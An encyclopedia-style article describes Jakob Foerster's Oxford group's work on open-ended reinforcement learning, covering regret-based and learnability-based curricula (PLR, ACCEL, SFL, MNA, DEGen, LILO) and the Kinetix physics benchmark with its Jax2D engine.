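# Jakob Foerster's open-ended learning work: Kinetix, JaxLife and regret-based curricula

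## Background: training agents on automatically chosen tasks

Open-ended learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with systems that keep producing new tasks or behaviours indefinitely. One practical form trains an artificial agent on a very large supply of simulated tasks, in the hope that enough varied practice will prepare it for tasks it has never met. This requires choosing where the tasks come from and which one the agent should practise next. Jakob Foerster's laboratory at the University of Oxford addressed both problems in three works from 2024. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examines how to score training tasks. Kinetix is a space of two-dimensional physics tasks, and JaxLife is a simulated world in which agents evolve.

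The laboratory is FLAIR, the Foerster Lab for AI Research, in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, where Foerster is an associate professor. He is the last author of all three works, which in machine learning usually indicates the head of the group. Alex Rutherford and Michael Beukman share first authorship of "No Regrets", Michael Matthews is listed first on Kinetix, and Chris Lu is listed first on JaxLife. Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Deep RL and the future of AI*, reported that Foerster had returned part-time to Meta's research laboratory FAIR in September 2024. In June 2026 the University of Oxford announced that he would lead the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), one of two laboratories that will share £60 million of public money over six years. BOLD combines FLAIR and four other research groups, with Foerster as Founding Director, according to the University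 of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*.

### Reinforcement learning and brittle agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, in practice a neural network. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return. Many methods also train a value function, which predicts the return the agent will get from its current situation.

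An agent trained with reinforcement learning can become very good at its training tasks but remain poor at anything else. Deep reinforcement learning had succeeded at Atari games, Go and StarCraft, but Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) observed in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that its agents often failed in environments only slightly different from those they had trained in. An agent that has practised on twenty mazes, for example, may have only memorised twenty routes. The obvious remedy is more varied training tasks, but variety is hard to specify by hand. Someone designing a warehouse robot to pick objects out of a bin cannot list every way the objects might pile up.

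### Levels, teachers and regret

The designer can, however, say what varies. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) builds on this idea with a framework called unsupervised environment design (UED). The designer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls, start and goal in a maze. Fixing all of these settings gives one concrete task, called a level. The space of possible levels is large; even a five-by-five grid of open or blocked cells has more than 33 million wall layouts. A "teacher" process chooses or generates levels while a "student" agent trains on them, and the choice can change as the student improves. The student is usually tested zero-shot, meaning on levels it never trained on and with no further training.

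What should the teacher choose? Suppose that a student gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal of a maze and 0 otherwise, ignore discounting, and take three mazes:

| Maze | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly open room | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Long winding corridor | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Goal sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A random teacher chooses levels without using these numbers, a method called domain randomisation. Its weakness is that randomly scattered blocks seldom line up into corridors, so the student sees many levels like the open room and few like the corridor. A worst-case teacher picks the level with the lowest student return, which is the sealed maze. The student learns nothing there because no action changes its reward, and a teacher that keeps minimising the student's return drifts towards such levels. A teacher that picks the level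 with the highest regret chooses the corridor, where the student does badly and could do much better.

Regret is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the agent gets there:

Regret(π, θ) = V(π\*, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on it, and π\* is the best policy for that level. An unsolvable maze has zero regret because even the best policy fails there.

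The formula requires π\*, which is unknown. Dennis and colleagues replaced it with a second agent, the antagonist, which trains on the same levels as the student. In their method, PAIRED, the teacher's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return, which rewards the teacher for levels that the antagonist can solve and the student cannot. On a hand-designed labyrinth, PAIRED students reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for students of a worst-case teacher and 0% for those trained on random levels. On another hard maze, PAIRED students succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. These numbers are rough, since they come from ten trials with each of five trained agents, and training on random levels has given much better results in later experiments.

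The more lasting contribution was a guarantee that, under certain conditions, the student's policy is a minimax regret policy, meaning that it makes the largest regret over all levels as small as possible. This holds if the game between student, antagonist and teacher reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its strategy alone, and if the antagonist and teacher are also jointly playing their best response to the student. Dennis and colleagues also showed that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level if two further conditions hold. First, every outcome must be clearly a success or a failure, with a gap in return between the worst success and the best failure that is wider than the spread of returns within either class. Second, there must be some policy that succeeds on every solvable level. The regret of such a policy never exceeds the spread within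 a class, while any policy that fails on a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap and so cannot be a minimax regret policy.

The guarantee applies at equilibrium, and no theorem shows that training reaches it. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that learning with several agents may not converge. Before equilibrium, the teacher relies on an estimate of regret whose accuracy is limited by the antagonist's skill. When Jiang and colleagues tried PAIRED on a car-racing task in 2021, the teacher found tracks that happened to favour the antagonist, the tracks grew simpler over time, and the student drove badly even on easy ones.

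### PLR, its robust variant and ACCEL

Training a teacher is hard, and one can do without it by generating levels at random and keeping the useful ones. This is the idea of Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced. In the form that later UED work uses, it runs as follows:

1. Before each episode, a weighted coin toss decides between a new random level and an old one from a buffer.
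2. The student plays the level and trains on the result.
3. A score function turns the episode into a number. The original one takes the average size of the value function's errors, the gaps between predicted and estimated actual returns.
4. The level enters the buffer, or stays there, if its score is high enough.
5. When the coin toss calls for an old level, the program draws one at random, favouring high scores and levels it has not used for a long time.

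The score is based on the idea that a student at the edge of its ability sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so its value function keeps making mistakes. On a level it has no hope of solving, the student fails every time, and the value function soon predicts this correctly. When levels are drawn, their ranks matter more than their raw scores. In the simplest setting, three stored levels get weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the top level gets about 55% of the score-based draws. Levels that haven't been used for a long time are also favored, because their old scores may not reflect the student's current ability.

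PLR worked well in practice but had no theory behind it. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues, including Foerster, supplied one by treating the buffer as a teacher that selects levels to maximise regret. They replaced the value-error score with closer approximations of regret, since calculating it exactly would need an oracle. They also introduced "robust" PLR, in which the student trains only on replayed levels and plays new random levels only so that the program can score them.

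The argument for discarding data from random levels is again about equilibrium. Let q be the share of training on levels chosen by regret, with the rest on random levels. At equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret can exceed the best achievable figure by up to 2(1 − q) times the range of possible returns. When q is one half, that bound equals the whole range and so guarantees nothing, but when q is 1 the excess is zero. In experiments consistent with this theory, robust PLR beat ordinary PLR on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, after half as many network updates. Two limitations acknowledged in the 2021 paper are that it does not prove training reaches equilibrium and that a buffer can hold only levels the random generator produces.

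ACCEL addresses that second weakness. In a large space of levels, a random draw will rarely suit an already capable student, and PLR cannot build on a good level once it has found one. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, added mutation. After the student trains on a replayed level, the program makes a few random edits to it, such as adding or removing blocks in a maze or moving the goal. The student plays the edited level without learning from it, and the level joins the buffer if its estimated regret is high. Over many small edits, empty rooms can become intricate mazes. The paper states the assumption behind this method, which is that levels that differ by a small edit should have similar regret. In the paper's maze tests, ACCEL solved nearly everything, while the next best method, robust PLR, stayed below 80%.

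Foerster also co-authored the ACCEL paper. His group's later paper "No Regrets" criticised the approximations of regret that PLR and ACCEL use, a line of work he had helped to build. The methods are still in use. For example, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts PLR's rule for drawing levels from the buffer.

### Simulation on the graphics processor

All of these methods need an enormous number of simulated steps, and for years simulation was the slowest part of training. The neural network ran on a graphics processor (GPU) while the environment ran on an ordinary processor, and data had to move between them at every step. Researchers can now use JAX, a Python library, to write environments that run on the GPU alongside the learning algorithm. The whole training loop then stays on one chip, which can simulate thousands of copies of the environment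 in parallel.

Foerster told Cashin-Garbutt that academic groups could now run experiments "around 1,000 times faster than before". Measured gains in this field are smaller but still large. In *minimax*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) noted that UED experiments had often taken several weeks, and reported speed-ups of more than 120 times from a JAX library. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the survival game Crafter in JAX, where it ran up to 250 times faster. They also extended it into a much harder game on which existing methods, including UED, made little progress.

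In *JaxUED*, Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) released short JAX versions of PLR, ACCEL and other UED methods, and cut an ACCEL run of about 246 million steps from 104 hours to one, though on different hardware. The faster runs let them recheck old comparisons, and they found domain randomisation, which trains on random levels, to be competitive. Agents trained this way solved 69% of the test mazes, against 72% for PLR, 66% for robust PLR and 72% for ACCEL, differences that fall within the variation between runs. Earlier papers had found random levels clearly worse, so the result raises doubts about the field's premise that choosing levels helps. Part of the change may come from the implementation, since Coward and colleagues let unfinished episodes carry over from one update to the next when training on random levels, while earlier code discarded them.

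### What counts as open-ended

UED gives a student a changing stream of levels, but such a stream isn't necessarily open-ended. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes calling a system open-ended for an observer if the sequence of artifacts it produces, such as designs, levels or policies, is both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is novel if, for any fixed t, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict: for every T > t there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). It is learnable if seeing more of the history always reduces this error: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

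AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, counts as open-ended if the artifacts are its successive policies during training. Expert players find its moves surprising and can improve by studying them, yet later versions still find ways to beat them. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and then sees nothing new. Switching the television at random between unrelated channels restores novelty but removes learnability, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

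Under this definition, a system can be open-ended for a limited time, which is relevant to UED. Hughes and colleagues consider AdA open-ended to a human observer, but only for about a month of training. AdA is an agent trained on levels prioritised for their learning potential from a space of 25 billion task variants. After that month the novelty levels off, which they attribute to the size of the agent's network and the limited richness of the task space.

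## Regret and learnability: how to choose the next task

Exact regret is rarely available, so PLR and ACCEL rank levels by a proxy calculated from the student's own episodes, usually Positive Value Loss or Maximum Monte Carlo. Both proxies depend on the student's value function, which predicts the return still to come.

### Two stand-ins for regret

Positive Value Loss (PVL) measures how far an episode went better than the value function predicted. At each step t the program computes a prediction error from the reward rₜ and the predicted returns V before and after the step:

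δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

Here oₜ is the student's observation. The program adds the later errors to the current one, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ per step (λ is a setting between 0 and 1). It replaces negative sums with zero and averages over the T steps of the episode:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 )

PVL is only loosely linked to regret. An episode that beats the prediction shows that the student had room to do better. But hard levels more often produce episodes that fall short of the prediction, and PVL discards those errors, as Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*.

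Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) looks more like regret:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(oₜ) )

MaxMC estimates regret by subtracting the value function's prediction of the student's current return from R_max, the highest return the student has ever had on the level. The estimate can therefore be wrong when the value function is wrong. Suppose a student has mastered a level, with a best return of 1, but the value function predicts only 0.6. MaxMC is then 0.4, while the true regret is 0. On another level, the student succeeds half the time and the value function predicts 0.8. MaxMC is 0.2 there, while the true regret is 0.5, so a program that ranks levels by MaxMC would pick the mastered one.

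### What the scores picked out

Rutherford and colleagues looked for such errors in JaxNav, their JAX robot navigation simulator. A wheeled robot has to cross an 11-by-11-metre map to a goal without hitting a wall. It receives only distance readings from a simulated laser scanner, its own speed and the direction of the goal. The team took the best agent from their PLR runs with MaxMC, ran it on random levels and collected 2,500, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate. They then replayed these levels and compared each score with the success rate p and with p(1−p), which they call learnability.

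MaxMC correlated slightly with success rate and not at all with learnability. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that solved levels ranked alongside half-solved ones. The abstract of "No Regrets" makes the stronger claim that the approximations correlate with success rate and not with regret, but a slight correlation for one agent in one environment is weak evidence for that.

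The contents of the buffers are better evidence. Averaged over training, students solved the levels in PLR's MaxMC buffer 84% of the time, and the median level 98% of the time. For ACCEL with MaxMC, the figures were 97% and 100%. Mean learnability in these buffers was 0.01 to 0.02 out of a possible 0.25, about the same as for unfiltered random levels. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because a robot that sees so little of the map cannot predict its return well.

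They also asked whether regret itself would work if they could calculate it. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, regret on a solvable level is 1 − p. They trained agents on the levels with the highest 1 − p, using an oracle that admitted only solvable levels. With one robot in JaxNav, these agents were the only ones to match the team's new method, described below. So regret seems a sound target in that setting, but the result depended heavily on the oracle. Without it, unsolvable levels have the highest 1 − p, and the same score performed poorly.

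### Learnability and Sampling For Learnability

The product p(1 − p) is a rough measure of how much the student can be expected to improve on a task, because p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the student something to reinforce, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. It is also the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, so it is highest where the student is least consistent.

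The idea is older than "No Regrets". Carlos Florensa and colleagues trained agents on goals of intermediate difficulty in 2018. In 2023 Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues derived p(1−p) for two simple learning settings, where picking the task with the highest p(1−p) gives the largest expected improvement at each step. Their agents practised on a fixed pool of tasks, whereas Rutherford and colleagues draw from a practically unlimited supply.

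| Level | Success rate p | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, never yet solved | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Solvable, rarely solved | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Solvable, solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solvable, nearly mastered | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Solvable, mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two measures differ most on a solvable level that the student has never solved, which regret ranks first and learnability ranks last, tied with the impossible levels. Because learnability treats unsolved and impossible levels alike, it is easy to compute without knowing which levels are solvable. But the student gets no deliberate practice on a hard level until it has solved it at least once, by luck or by transfer from easier levels.

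Sampling For Learnability (SFL) turns the measure into a training method. With its default settings it works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels.
2. Run the current student for 2,000 steps on each one, without learning, and record its success rate.
3. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1−p).
4. For 50 training updates, use batches of 256 levels, half of them drawn evenly from the kept levels and half new random ones.
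5. Replace the kept levels by starting again at step 1.

The best settings varied. In JaxNav the team kept only 100 levels and trained on nothing else.

Each refresh takes 10 million simulated steps, more than the roughly 6.6 million that a JaxNav student trains on between refreshes. It takes less time than the step count suggests, because a graphics processor runs thousands of levels in parallel and computes no network updates for them. A run with one robot took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR and 84 for robust PLR.

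The team tried giving equal scores to all levels with a success rate p strictly between 0 and 1. This was worse than p(1−p) but still beat every earlier UED method in JaxNav and in a second environment, XLand-Minigrid. Much of the gain therefore comes from dropping the levels that the student always or never solves. Another score fell steadily as p rose, like regret, but gave zero to never-solved levels. It did as well as learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid.

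### A test on the worst levels

UED papers usually test agents on a few hand-designed levels, which are arbitrary and a poor measure of worst-case performance. Rutherford and colleagues proposed a test based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance of the average outcome in the worst α% of cases. They draw 10,000 random solvable levels, run the agent ten times on each, and find the α% on which it did worst. Because some levels end up in this group through bad luck alone, they run the agent on them again and report the average success rate from the new runs. At α = 100 the result is the average over all levels.

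With one robot in JaxNav, all methods had similar averages over the whole set of levels, and SFL did best on the worst levels. With four robots, SFL beat the other methods on hand-designed maps and on 100 random ones. Every method had the same number of training updates in that comparison, but an SFL run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run about 18.

In Minigrid, the standard maze environment, most methods tied on the hand-designed mazes, but SFL did best on the worst-case test. On easier mazes, with at most 30 walls instead of 60, the methods performed similarly even in the worst cases. In XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with three million sets of rules and goals, SFL beat PLR and domain randomisation given the same computing time. ACCEL could not be tested there because the levels come from a fixed database. SFL's advantage is in the rare levels where agents trained with other methods fail,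 so a test of average success can miss it.

### When a good score stops helping

SFL assumes that every attempt ends in success or failure and that levels are deterministic. If a coin toss decides the outcome, the success rate stays at one half and keeps the level at the top of the ranking, although the student can learn nothing from it. SFL also lacks the minimax guarantee, which applies only to a teacher that maximises regret. Because it relies on random levels, it needs a generator that produces useful ones reasonably often.

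Regret has a similar problem with chance and hidden information, even when a program can calculate it exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024), another paper with Foerster as last author, illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end in one and the right end in the other, and the student cannot see which maze it is in. The reward is 1 for reaching the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. The best the student can do across both mazes is guess, for an average return of 0. If it knew which maze it was in, it could get 1, so its regret is 1 and no training can lower it. Suppose the other levels are ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal. Regret there is never above 0.9, so a regret-maximising teacher keeps choosing the T-mazes and the student may never learn to solve the rest.

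Learnability would not help here. A student that guesses solves each T-maze half the time, which gives the highest possible learnability.

Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy that works in rounds. The first round finds a minimax regret policy as usual. Each later round fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels already chosen, then plays the regret game again on the remaining levels, until none are left. The team proved that this keeps the original guarantee and that the worst regret on the remaining levels never rises from one round to the next. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, is a proof of concept, since going through every level is infeasible in a large space.

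The older guarantee had another gap, in that it holds at an equilibrium that training may never reach. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, also with Foerster, found a version of the game that provably converges. The teacher has a fixed set of levels θᵢ and adjusts the probability yᵢ of choosing each, so as to maximise

Σᵢ yᵢ s(π, θᵢ) + αH(y)

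where s is the score, α is a positive weight and H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is larger when they are more evenly spread. Without this bonus the teacher would put everything on the single top-scoring level. With it, there is exactly one best set of probabilities for any given student. If the teacher learns much faster than the student, the two approach a point where neither can gain by a small adjustment.

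That is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium, and the proof covers only scores for which the student's gain is the teacher's loss. Regret meets this requirement, but learnability doesn't, because it rises when a student improves from a 10% to a 50% success rate on a level. In practice, the method, NCC, still uses learnability and relaxes some of the proof's assumptions because this works better. Monette and colleagues replaced p(1−p) with the variance of the return, which gives the same number for success-or-failure levels and also covers graded rewards. NCC beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

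### Back to regret: MNA and DEGen

Mead and colleagues, Foerster among them, went back to approximating regret. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), starts from the fact that in a deterministic level a policy can repeat the first k steps of an episode exactly and then carry on as the student normally would. The best policy must do at least as well as the best of these options. For an episode that passes through states sₜ, sₜ₊₁, … the value of the best option within n steps is

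Vₙᵐᵃˣ(sₜ) = max over k ≤ n of [ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) ]

The score at step t is this maximum minus the same expression at k = n, which estimates how the episode turned out. For example, suppose a student starts where the value function predicts 0.5, reaches a junction worth 0.8 and turns into a dead end worth 0.3. Ignoring discounting, the score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. MNA averages these gaps over different values of n and over the whole episode, so it responds to episodes that went wrong, which PVL ignores. An overconfident value function could give an impossible level a high score, so the program sets MNA to zero on any level the student has never solved. As a result, MNA, like learnability, misses solvable levels the student hasn't solved yet.

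Mead and colleagues combined MNA with a teacher that builds levels. Earlier teachers of this kind, such as PAIRED's, designed a whole maze and then received a single reward, which gave little information about which walls had mattered. In their method, Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen), the teacher builds the maze while the student explores it. Whenever empty squares come into the student's view, the teacher fills them before the student moves. Each choice earns the teacher a reward based on the student's next few steps, and the teacher doesn't build parts of the maze that the student never sees.

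The hardest test added a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the student can walk around the door and ignore the key, so levels that require the key are rare. The table gives average success over eight runs on hand-designed test levels. It includes Sokoban, a puzzle where you push boxes onto marked squares.

| Method | Ordinary mazes | Mazes with keys | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 52% | 0% |
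| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

Mead and colleagues call SFL's result with keys poor and suggest that a score based only on the final outcome misses too much of what happened on the way. SFL still did far better than PLR with MaxMC, which supports "No Regrets" on this point, but every method with MNA clearly beat SFL.

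The results were reversed in Sokoban, where ACCEL did best with MaxMC, the score that "No Regrets" had criticised, and SFL solved almost nothing. One unreachable box makes a Sokoban puzzle impossible, so most random puzzles can't be solved, and many of the rest are hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may be better than MNA when hard levels make up a larger share of the random levels that score above zero. SFL probably found too few puzzles with a success rate above zero.

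DEGen's advantage grew with maze size. After training on 21-by-21 mazes with keys, it reached 80%, against 43% for PLR with MNA and 31% for ACCEL with MNA. But each DEGen run takes about 26 hours, roughly four times as long as PLR or ACCEL. The comparisons gave each method the same number of student updates rather than the same amount of time, and Mead and colleagues accept that replay methods may be the better choice for small mazes.

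### Uses beyond mazes

The Oxford group later used SFL in Kinetix, and learnability has also been applied to language models. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025), with Foerster as last author, treats each question in a mathematics dataset as a level and the model as the student. Common training methods reinforce answers that score above the model's average on the same question. If all its attempts succeed, or all fail, no answer beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

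Foster and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected improvement from one update is at most p(1−p) times another factor. High learnability therefore allows a large improvement but doesn't guarantee one. The bound doesn't hold for the standard form of GRPO, a popular training algorithm, which rescales rewards in a way that cancels the effect.

Before each update, LILO draws about four times as many questions as it needs, has the model try each one eight times, and trains on those with the highest learnability. Unlike SFL, it keeps no buffer of questions, because a buffer made the language models overfit badly. The experiments trained small models, Rho-1B with PPO and VinePPO and Qwen-2.5-1.5B with GRPO. The training sets were GSM8K (8,000 school problems), MATH (12,000 competition problems) and ORZ57K (57,000 mixed questions).

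| Algorithm and training set | Test accuracy without LILO | With LILO | Reduction in training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The gains are consistent but small, and the extra attempts make each iteration slower. With PPO, an iteration takes 280 seconds instead of 220, so a 2.5-fold saving in steps becomes about a twofold saving in time. LILO also barely improved Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already been trained heavily with reinforcement learning, even though plenty of questions still had high learnability. Foster and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi k1.5 used a different rule, sampling questions in proportion to 1 − p, which is the regret when every question has a correct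 answer.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses a language model to write new levels as program code for the survival game Craftax, and uses learnability to choose which existing level the model should modify next. Agents reached an average return of 48.6, against 41.6 for the best alternative, ordinary training without a curriculum. SFL and PLR, which could only choose among random maps, did not beat ordinary training. Choosing the level to modify at random still gave 46.4, so most of the gain came from the new levels. Choosing by learnability mattered more for late skills. Success against one advanced enemy, the gnome warrior, fell from 14.7% to 0.6% when the choice was random. The paper also repeats the warning about levels that depend on chance, and suggests tracking how fast the success rate changes, since it would not change on such levels.

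Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, kept regret and tried to estimate it better. They add to PVL the error of a separate model that predicts what the student will observe next. They also favour levels that seem to make other levels easier once the student has practised them. They call this property co-learnability, but it is unrelated to p(1−p). In mazes, TRACED reached 66% average success after 10,000 updates, compared with 54% for ACCEL after 10,000 and 65% for robust PLR after 20,000. In JaxNav with four robots, Cho and colleagues found that TRACED performed about as well as SFL, in three runs that were roughly a fifth as long as those in "No Regrets".

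## Kinetix: one agent for many physics tasks

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) introduced a space of two-dimensional physics tasks in which an agent may have to walk, grasp an object or land a spacecraft. These tasks are much more varied than the levels from a maze generator, which can produce millions of levels but only mazes. Matthews and colleagues trained a single agent on random samples from this space and tested it on tasks that people had designed. They presented the work as an oral at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference.

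### One rule for every scene

A Kinetix scene contains four kinds of object: circles, convex polygons, joints and thrusters. A joint connects two shapes, either rigidly or as a hinge, and a hinge can carry a motor. A thruster pushes its shape in one direction. The agent controls every motor and thruster. In the main experiments, it could run each motor at full power in either direction or leave it off, and turn each thruster on or off.

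Every scene has one green shape and one blue shape, and the agent's goal is always to make them touch, which ends the episode with a reward of 1. Some scenes also have red shapes. If the green shape touches a red one, the episode ends with a reward of −1.

A Kinetix task might have a green box with two circles attached by motorized hinges as wheels, and a blue ball at the other end of the floor. The agent has to get the green object to the blue one, in this case by driving. If the box has a thruster instead of wheels and the ball is on a high ledge, the goal is the same but the agent has to fly. If the green object is a loose ball beside a jointed arm, the agent has to learn to grasp or push it.

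An untrained agent rarely makes green touch blue by accident, so Matthews and colleagues added a small reward at each step for bringing the two closer:

Rₜᵈ = κ(dₜ − dₜ₊₁)

Here dₜ is the distance between the green and blue shapes, and κ is a weight small enough to keep this reward from dominating. Ignoring discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to κ times the overall reduction in distance, so moving back and forth earns nothing. But the agent loses reward whenever it has to back away from the goal first.

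### How different tasks run in parallel

To make billions of training steps practical, the team wrote Jax2D, a physics engine based on Box2D. A graphics processor is fastest when it applies the same instructions to many sets of numbers at once. Brax, another JAX engine, builds the structure of a body into the program, so it cannot simulate differently shaped bodies in the same batch.

Jax2D treats that structure as data. Scenes of a given size have the same number of slots for each kind of object, and unused slots stay inactive. At each time step, the program applies gravity, motors and thrusters, then repeatedly adjusts velocities so that shapes do not overlap and joints stay connected. It runs the collision calculation for every pair of shapes, even those far apart, because skipping some pairs would require different instructions for different scenes. Most of these calculations have no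 effect, but they allow a pinball table and a running robot to be simulated in the same batch.

Jax2D simulated up to 9.0 million steps per second, about 4.5 times as many as Box2D. With reinforcement learning included, Jax2D ran 824,000 steps per second, more than 30 times as many as Box2D's 24,000. Part of that larger gap comes from the training software, since the Box2D agent used a different library and had to move data between processors. Box2D was faster with fewer than 1,024 parallel environments. A billion training steps in Kinetix took 7 to 14 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the size of the levels.

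### Random levels, test levels and the network

The generator starts with an empty room and adds shapes one by one, either loose or attached to an existing shape, trying to avoid overlaps. It includes one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster. It also discards levels where green reaches blue without the agent doing anything. It cannot discard impossible levels, because there is usually no practical way to tell whether a level can be solved.

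The team also designed 74 test levels by hand. Some recreate standard benchmarks, such as the walker and hopper from the MuJoCo simulator, and others are new, including a catapult and a lorry. Both random and hand-made levels come in three sizes, with these maximum numbers of objects:

| Size | Polygons | Circles | Joints | Thrusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
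| Large | 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Four of the polygons are always the floor, ceiling and side walls.

The agent's network has to handle any combination of these objects. It receives each one as a list of properties, such as position, speed, mass and friction, and processes the lists with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer updates its description of each object using a weighted mixture of information from the others. Unlike a language model, the Kinetix network gets no information about order, so listing the same objects in a different order makes no difference. Some parts of the network compare all shapes, while others compare only shapes that are touching or connected by joints. Further layers add information about the joints and thrusters.

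Training lasted 5 billion steps and used SFL, which tests random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability, p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. Kinetix suits SFL because its physics is deterministic and every attempt either succeeds or fails. Screening took relatively little compute. The program tested 12,288 levels for 512 steps each, 6.3 million steps in total, and then trained for about 67 million steps before screening again.

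In preliminary tests on medium and large levels, neither PLR nor ACCEL did significantly better than domain randomisation. Both used MaxMC, the score that had led them to fill their buffers with already mastered levels in JaxNav. On medium levels, SFL with a network that received the scene as one long list of numbers did better than domain randomisation with the transformer, so choosing the levels well mattered more than the network's design in that comparison.

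### What the agent could do without further training

On small levels, the agent soon beat a random policy and learned to solve most of the hand-made tests. It solved fewer medium levels, and its progress on large ones was slow and uneven. SFL beat domain randomisation at all three sizes. On large levels, agents trained with domain randomisation did worse than a random policy.

Performance also fell during training on some levels, such as a medium level called Thrust-Control, but the averages don't show this. Matthews and colleagues suggested that large random levels are more often impossible to solve, which leaves the agent with less useful practice.

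The researchers also tested whether the agent could steer unfamiliar bodies. They placed a body in the middle of a level and a blue target out of reach at the top, so the best the agent could do was stop the body directly underneath. Over 2,000 random levels for each type of body, they compared the body's horizontal position with the target's. The correlation was very strong for a car and a thruster-driven body, and slightly weaker for a snake. It was weaker still, but positive, for bodies randomly assembled by the program from three shapes. A random policy showed no such correlation. The agent had therefore learned something about movement that carried over between bodies, although its control of arbitrary ones was limited.

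### Why progress on large levels stalled

Later work suggests that the levels were only part of the problem. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026), Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, including Foerster, ran the original SFL setup for longer. Performance stopped improving before 10 billion steps and then declined. They trace the plateau to PPO, the learning algorithm used in Kinetix.

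PPO collects a batch of experience, makes many small updates to the network using that batch, and then collects a new one. If the policy changes too much based on a limited batch, it partly fits the noise in that batch, and the agent keeps moving around a good policy without settling on it. Running more environments in parallel provides more experience per batch, and the policy changes less for each step of experience.

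Beukman and colleagues increased the number of environments from 2,048 to just over a million, spread across 128 GPUs. Performance on random levels then kept rising for up to a trillion steps, 200 times the length of the original training. Large levels improved most, and results on the hand-made levels followed the same trend with more noise. Screening more levels for SFL without adding training environments did not prevent the plateau. The weak results on large levels in 2024 therefore reflect the training setup as much as the tasks.

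In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) checked whether the student's network deteriorated during training. In PLR runs on large levels, the network's weights grew and its value function became worse at distinguishing promising situations from poor ones. PLR kept replaying levels with low success rates and low learnability.

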